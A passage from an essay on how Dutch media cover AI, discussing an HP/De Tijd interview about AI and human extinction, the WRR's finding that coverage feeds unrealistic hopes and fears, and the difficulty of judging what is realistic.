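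In October HP/De Tijd gave the subject much more space. In *Met een AI-brein kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken* ("With an AI brain you can't finish a sentence yourself any more", 2026), Nathalie Huigsloot asked Hermans and the software developer Bert Hubert whether the end of humanity was a realistic prospect or something for a science-fiction film. Extinction draws the reader in, but the headline, a quotation, is about a loss that people could notice in themselves this year. That focus is close to what DAIR wanted from the press in 2023.

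The WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy, had already found that media coverage of AI feeds unrealistic hopes and fears. According to his critics, Klöpping has fed both, since until recently he always had a cheerful story about a nice new app. But it is hard to judge a particular article by this finding, because somebody first has to decide what is realistic. A journalist who predicted in 2021 that a computer program would solve hundreds of open mathematical problems within five years would clearly have seemed to be feeding unrealistic hopes.
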